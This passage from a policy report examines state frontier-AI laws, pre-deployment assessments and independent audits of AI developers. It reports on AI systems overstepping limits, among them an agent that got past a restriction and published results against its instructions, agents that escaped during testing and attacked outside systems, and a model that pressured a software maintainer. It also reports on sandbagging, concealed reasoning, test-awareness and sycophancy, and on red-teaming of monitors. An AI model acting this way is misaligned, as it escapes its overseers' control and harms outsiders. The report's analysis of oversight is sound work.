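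New York's arrangements look stronger. A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services will receive reports, write detailed rules and charge large developers for its running costs, so its staffing will not depend entirely on the state budget. The office can also consider requiring more information after an incident. Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, and there too only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

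The fullest review of the first year of California's SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The review supports the law as a first step but finds the checking underdeveloped. According to the review, California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

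Officials also haven't settled some basic questions, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Until they do, neither companies nor their supervisors can be sure what good compliance looks like.

The review's lead writer, Scott Singer, and another of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked on the 2025 state report that first proposed the "trust but verify" approach. Kevin Wei, who answered the 2024 survey, was also in the writing group. The review's criticisms are therefore more credible than its praise, since people who favour the approach had little reason to exaggerate its gaps.

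The contributors' careers also show how few people have the expertise that regulators need. Since working on the review, Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which gains someone who knows the law well. Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI. National security experts have warned that governments depend too heavily on the industry's knowledge. State agencies have to compete for the same few people with companies that can usually pay more.

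From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to give the legislature an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary is due a year later.

### Do mandates burden developers or fix immature methods in law?

Critics of mandates argue that the science of testing AI changes too quickly to write into law. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also feared the rules would hold back useful innovation. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for avoiding rigid technical requirements and pre-release approval. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules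 can.

The worry about immature methods is reasonable. Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had barred the release of any model that matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. When OpenAI's o3 reached that level the next year, officials would have had to block the model or rewrite the rule, with little evidence of how the score related to the risk of real attacks.

But this objection applies mainly to laws that prescribe a test or make a release depend on its result. A law that requires companies to report incidents doesn't commit anyone to a method of testing. A law that requires them to let outsiders check their work doesn't either, as long as the outsiders can choose the tests.

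Supporters of regulation reply that waiting has drawbacks too. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. Laws like SB 53 are meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform better rules later. The Californian experts who first proposed this approach drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about the dangers of smoking. Wheeler (2026) argues more broadly in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that companies will not reliably put the public interest first without outside pressure.

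It is easy to overstate the burden on developers of laws that exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties. Leading developers already publish most of what SB 53 requires. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The more practical complaint is that state requirements overlap. A developer may soon have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and also pass an audit in Illinois. New York's law allows its regulator to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, which would reduce the duplication, but no such rule exists.

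Flexible laws avoid locking companies into a poor method, but they don't guarantee that companies will use a good one. The experts' high ratings assumed good implementation, so they are weaker support for a law that lets each company decide what good implementation means.

California has written one immature method, the computation threshold, into law. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed that power when they narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, so changing the threshold now requires a new law.

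## Do pre-deployment assessments find the dangers and change what is released?

Pre-deployment assessments have found dangers, and companies have responded by delaying models and adding safeguards. But assessments have also missed faults that users noticed within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes one incident as the most severe the company has seen. It happened during testing, so a check before release would have come too late.

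### From test results to a release decision

Companies that use danger thresholds write them down before testing, which makes it harder to redefine "dangerous" after an inconvenient result. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

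A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's testing of Astra in August 2026 shows how a company decides whether a model has reached this threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and some of the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Separate tests led by specialists had similar results.

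OpenAI acted before it had all this evidence. On 6 August, after a few days of testing, staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical capability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company announced this the next day and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It did not say that the model had reached the threshold until 1 September.

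Acting on "cannot rule out" makes sense when a missed danger would cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose that extra precautions cost $50 million, and that they would prevent a loss of $5 billion if the model is dangerous. They are worth taking whenever the probability of danger exceeds

50 million / 5 billion = 0.01, or 1%.

A test therefore doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous to justify a change of plan.

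Under the framework, a bad result does not automatically block a release. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The executives who decide are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

### Why a reassuring result can mislead

A capability test shows only what a model did with the tools, time and number of attempts that the testers allowed. A few attempts can miss a danger, as with the small trial of the Beam model. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, testers who try ten times have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while someone who tries 200 times has a 98% chance.

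Persistence caused a similar problem with a model that OpenAI had designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried the model saw unwanted behaviour that the company's usual evaluations had missed. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour getting past a restriction and then published its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from these failures and later restored access under closer monitoring. An evaluation should therefore last about as long as the work people will give the model.

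A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that this had become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Under OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines, staff should track whether models detect tests and adjust their behaviour, according to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

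A model that recognises a test could hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, or hide a tendency by behaving well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released Astra, reports that the model managed to underperform without getting caught when testers told it to. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. The tests show that Astra can hide an ability when instructed, but not that it does so unprompted, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Still, a low score from a model that can hide an ability is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than the same score from a model that can't.

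The second possibility affects tests of behaviour, including the one in which Astra never attacked the bait OpenAI left for it. A model might leave the bait alone because it stays within the limits of its task or because it has recognised the bait, and the score is zero either way. Testers can reduce this doubt by making tests more like real work, but they can't copy everything about real use.

Scale is harder still to copy. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company put ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 at 500 million people a week. Suppose that testers hold 10,000 realistic conversations with a model and see no serious failure. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If every weekly user then had one such conversation, the number of failures could be as high as

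500,000,000 × 0.0003 = 150,000 a week.

That calculation also depends on testers recognising a failure when they see one. More short tests would not reveal harms that do not appear in any single conversation, such as a lonely person coming to depend on a chatbot over several months, or millions of people receiving the same slightly slanted advice.

### Cases where a warning changed a release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than it had applied to any earlier model. Unlike with previous models, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had not established that the model could do this, but as a precaution it added filters to block dangerous exchanges about such weapons and tightened security around the model's weights. The protections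 against misuse were narrow, and Anthropic did not expect them to affect most users.

The changes to Astra were more disruptive. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful hacking requests, monitored it for unauthorised actions and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. It released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company's policy had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold until it had worked out further safeguards.

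The assessment was not the only cause of the delay. OpenAI had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, in late July because of the Hugging Face incident, before it had the worrying test results. The assessment led to additional restrictions on work with Astra, but the incident had already given the company strong reasons to improve its security. Outsiders cannot tell how long the delay would have been with only the assessment or only the incident.

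OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions would also stop some legitimate work by people trying to repair weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Its monitors may also interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. If an assessment overstates a danger, these safeguards disrupt users' work for no benefit.

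A company can also add safeguards without waiting for a test to show they are needed. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) for Bloomberg. This is safer than relying on an uncertain test, but it makes the test matter less. If the company will apply the High safeguards whatever the score, the assessment can change the release only by showing that those safeguards don't work or that the model's risk is above High.

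### How OpenAI overrode its testers on GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed several kinds of review.

The model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

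OpenAI followed the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

More trial users probably wouldn't have helped. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes contributed to the sycophancy because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company also used such ratings to judge trials before launch. When training and testing both reward approval, sycophancy can look like an improvement, and a larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely.

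The case is therefore only partly a failure of detection, because some people had noticed that something was wrong. Their judgement carried less weight than a favourable measurement. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. That promise addresses the right problem, but it will be hard to keep when a delay is expensive and the doubt is difficult to put into words.

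### Harm during training and testing

GPT-4o's faults reached people through a release, whereas the Hugging Face incident happened during testing. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and the models compromised part of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds joined the attack. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions online. Some affected government websites, and some exposed private images from ChatGPT users.

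Thorough assessments involve a difficult trade-off, because testing a model with its safeguards off gives a better measurement but means running a more dangerous system. Safety then depends on how well the laboratory has contained it. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for released models at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the version being tested was more dangerous to outsiders than the released version.

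In August OpenAI gave details of its stricter isolation and wider monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and software rewards its better attempts.) The monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. On 28 August the company restarted a large training run it had held back until the new requirements were in place.

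These improvements did not stop a research model in training from gaining limited internet access on 20 September through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The model sent questions to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task for which it should have used only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had considered the risks beforehand, but its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough to proceed, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

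The September event, which involved sending questions to a chatbot, was minor compared with the July attack and closer to a near miss. It matters because OpenAI had just strengthened the control that failed, and its argument for safety had depended on that control. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It said in a statement to the press that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

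In the 2023 survey, experts were much less enthusiastic about assessing models before internal use than before public release. The events of 2026 suggest that internal use deserved more attention. If a company assesses a model only just before release, the model goes unassessed for months in which it may already be able to act on systems outside the laboratory.

### Reviews before training continues

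On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had already published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because AI systems gain new and complex behaviour as they improve, which makes them hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

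According to 卜, the documentation must cover how staff train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. Another staff member then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training stops automatically.

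The veto lets one person block a decision, which is a real change from a process in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides. The automatic stop also helps, because nobody has to choose to interrupt expensive work. But the people with vetoes are still senior employees of the company. A dissenting report is likely to expose a weak argument, but less likely to expose a mistaken assumption that all the staff share, as they may have about internet access.

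OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends the idea to later stages. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

That speed helps only once someone gives the order. Under the August monitoring plan, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging suspicious activity. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to check whether the most serious alerts were false alarms before they were expected to pause the work. If those limits still apply, a model could keep acting for about an hour before the 35 seconds begin.

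Companies may not take these reviews seriously. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's first pause and argued that laboratories should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios pointed out that nothing guarantees they will, given market pressure.

### Do assessed models cause less harm?

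There is evidence that some models behave better in tests after a company has found a problem and responded to it. On OpenAI's set of attempts to obtain disallowed hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of

(41 − 8.5) / 41 ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

Real attackers may use methods not in the set, and someone who fails once can try again, so the reduction in successful attacks could be much smaller. But OpenAI's other safeguards might stop some of the requests that the model accepts, which would make the remaining risk lower than 8.5% suggests.

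A simulation closer to ordinary work was based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agent. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. However, monitors can only flag misbehaviour they notice, and they may have missed more of Astra's because its written reasoning reveals less. Astra's better results in OpenAI's other tests make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference.

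OpenAI also reports that when it improved its long-running model's performance on tests derived from real failures, the model behaved more safely in actual use. This is the most relevant claim because it connects a test with later behaviour, but OpenAI gave no figures for it. OpenAI also replayed a small number of the earlier situations with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replay is stronger evidence for the new monitoring than for pre-deployment assessment, since the original assessment had missed these problems.

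None of this evidence compares an assessed model with a similar unassessed one. Comparing different companies' models would be misleading, because the most capable models tend to receive the most thorough assessments and can also do the most damage. They may cause more harm than weaker models even if the assessments work well. Comparing a model with its predecessor has a similar problem, because the two differ in abilities and training as well as in how the company tested them.

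Even a perfect comparison would take a very long time to show whether assessments prevent catastrophes. If AI would cause one catastrophe every ten years on average without assessments, and assessments halved that rate, the chance of no catastrophe in five years would be about 61% without assessments and 78% with them. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that assessments work.

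Lesser harms are common enough to study. Companies could randomly choose which minor updates receive an extended assessment and which receive the usual one, then compare the faults users find. GPT-4o received only five major updates in its first year, so several companies would have to pool their results. The experiment would have to exclude updates that might create severe risks, because deliberately giving them a weaker assessment would be wrong.

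An easier first step would be to count what assessments miss. If a company found 40 serious faults in a model before release, and users and researchers found ten more in the following year, the assessment caught at most 80% of the faults, since others may remain undiscovered. This would measure only detection, so the company would also need to publish which of the 40 faults it fixed and whether the fixes worked in real use.

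## Do third-party audits find what companies miss, and does it matter?

Independent audits can expose problems that companies hide or overlook, and in at least one industry better audits have also reduced harm. That evidence comes from factories in India, where researchers stopped companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Outside testers have found real faults in AI models, and companies have fixed some of them. But nobody has measured how much harm this testing has prevented, and companies still decide who may examine their models and how closely.

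### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's water and air, and report to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the usual one.

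| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

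Auditors usually charged less than a proper audit cost, so many were probably skipping measurements. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at plants in both groups. Under the usual system, 55.7% of the repeated readings met the legal limits, but auditors had reported that 84.5% did. The gap of 28.8 percentage points is a measure of false reporting. The new system reduced it by 23.4 points, or

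23.4 / 28.8 ≈ 0.81, or 81%.

Auditors under the usual system also tended to report readings just within the limit. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeated measurements, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was less likely to report that a plant complied when it worked under the new system. Most of the improvement therefore came from better incentives rather than better auditors.

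Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Limiting the influence of a few comparison plants with extremely high readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' records of violations.

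The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported much higher pollution as soon as accuracy affected their pay, but that comparison was not randomised. The trial also compared two kinds of audit, so it doesn't show how much a conventional audit achieves compared with no audit.

### Workplace inspections in California

A study of workplace safety comes closer to comparing audits with no audits. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces randomly chosen for state inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections reduced injuries by 9% and workers' compensation costs by 26%. The study found no damage to sales, credit ratings or employers' survival.

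These inspectors worked for the government and could penalise employers, so the result is more direct evidence for inspection by a public body with legal powers than for a private audit whose findings a company can ignore.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives applies best to AI, because an auditor who depends on a client's goodwill has a reason to be lenient whether the client makes dye or language models. Several other conditions differ between the two industries.

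In Gujarat the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second team could usually repeat a reading within a couple of weeks. AI testers have few agreed limits, and two honest teams can get different results from the same model because one tried harder or gave it better tools. A disagreement would therefore not prove that either team had cheated.

Random rechecks also work better when there is a lot to recheck. Suppose that an auditor files 100 readings, 30 of them false, and a second team repeats 20 at random. It is almost certain to find at least one false reading. If an AI auditor instead reports ten major results, three of them false, and a second team repeats two, the chance of catching a false one is only

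1 − (7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

With so few companies and audits, a regulator would have to repeat a much larger share of the work.

The Gujarati regulator also had a record of acting on violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants at least once. More truthful reports may change little if a company doesn't expect to be penalized for what they show. Of the regulators described earlier, only the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it has had little time to show whether it will.

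### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried a much simpler kind of compulsory AI audit. Under Local Law 144, passed in 2021, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. Some may not use such software, and those that do judge for themselves whether it plays a large enough part in a decision for the law to apply.

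In December 2025 the New York state comptroller published a review of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had already checked and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

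Neither investigation measured whether the audits reduced discrimination. The law sets no pass mark and does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in an audit, so even full compliance might have changed little. Leading AI developers are easier to identify than employers with hiring software, and thresholds for computation and revenue make it harder for them to declare themselves exempt. But a law on AI models could still fail in the same way if companies decide which models or uses an audit covers.

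### Faults that outsiders have found in AI models

The evidence on general-purpose models consists of individual findings. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI said some of the reports led to engineering fixes and others to changes in how it enforced its policies. This is good evidence that outside testing can change a company's safeguards, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have exploited the weaknesses.

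It is harder to tell which problems a company would have fixed without an audit. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived people so often in the tests. In its system card, Anthropic attributed the results largely to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault the company had also noticed itself and corrected before release. Apollo was right about the version it tested, but its warning may have made little difference to the released model.

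Outsiders have also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Updates* describes two of these tests from 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and found vulnerabilities there too. These findings are especially useful because a gap in monitoring can hide other faults.

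In one case, outside testing itself caused an incident. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often mentioned being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

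#### Checking what a company says

METR has also examined companies' arguments about risk. In May 2026, it judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the review. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on evidence from an earlier review, including passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen of METR's questions.

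A later review compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

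The difference mattered because a factor of two was close to one of Anthropic's warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. An outsider without access to the private report could not have seen how much doubt the public wording left out.

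METR's own estimate of 1.9 also depends on judgement, so an audit can narrow a disagreement like this without settling it. The estimate compares how fast scores on a broad index of model ability rose before and after October 2025, and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

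#### Measuring what both sides missed

A company and its auditor could learn more by recording their findings separately before comparing them. Suppose that the company lists 40 serious faults, the auditor lists 20, and ten appear on both lists. The auditor has found ten that the company missed. If the two searches were independent, the company caught half of the auditor's faults, which suggests that it caught about half of all the faults there were. The estimated total is therefore

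40 × 20 / 10 = 80.

Together the company and the auditor found 50 faults, so about 30 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It would understate the number of hidden faults if both teams used similar tests, because they would tend to find and miss the same ones. Still, it would give a better idea of an auditor's value than the auditor's list of findings alone.

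### How much auditors can see

METR's tests of Mythos 5 in June 2026 show how little an outsider may learn from limited access. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests. It thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

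Testing the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but OpenAI's incidents during training and testing support the argument.

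Companies began to give outside evaluators deeper access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw written reasoning. In the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI went further by admitting "embedded assessors", outside evaluators who work inside the company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
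|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Main subject | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
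| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. METR had been working at Anthropic since August on its study of AI research. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

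OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages.

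Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the company had not met Altman's pledge.

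Interviews with employees matter because auditors can request only the documents they know exist. An employee can mention a test the team dropped or a monitor everyone ignores. If the company must approve each interviewee, the most useful interviews may never happen.

### Who controls what the public learns

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing. The company can still remove evidence, however, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say which important findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other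 AI developers move faster.

That is a legitimate reason for redactions, since publishing details of how to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was investigating. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress should see the full version. Giving a regulator the unredacted report would keep the secrets from the public while letting someone other than the company and its auditor see them.

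OpenAI has agreed to something similar with Transluce, but the complete findings will go to a body within OpenAI's own governance. That body is the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can also say publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction, because unreleased models were involved in some of the worst incidents of 2026.

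### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Even an auditor allowed to interview staff depends on their willingness to speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

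The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

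Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts what information the researchers shared or whether they had permission. Companies do need to protect secrets, and employees are not entitled to tell an auditor whatever they like. But whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say may now give auditors only the approved answer. Written rules on what staff may tell assessors, with protection for anyone who follows them in good faith, would reduce that risk.

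### Designing audits that are hard to influence

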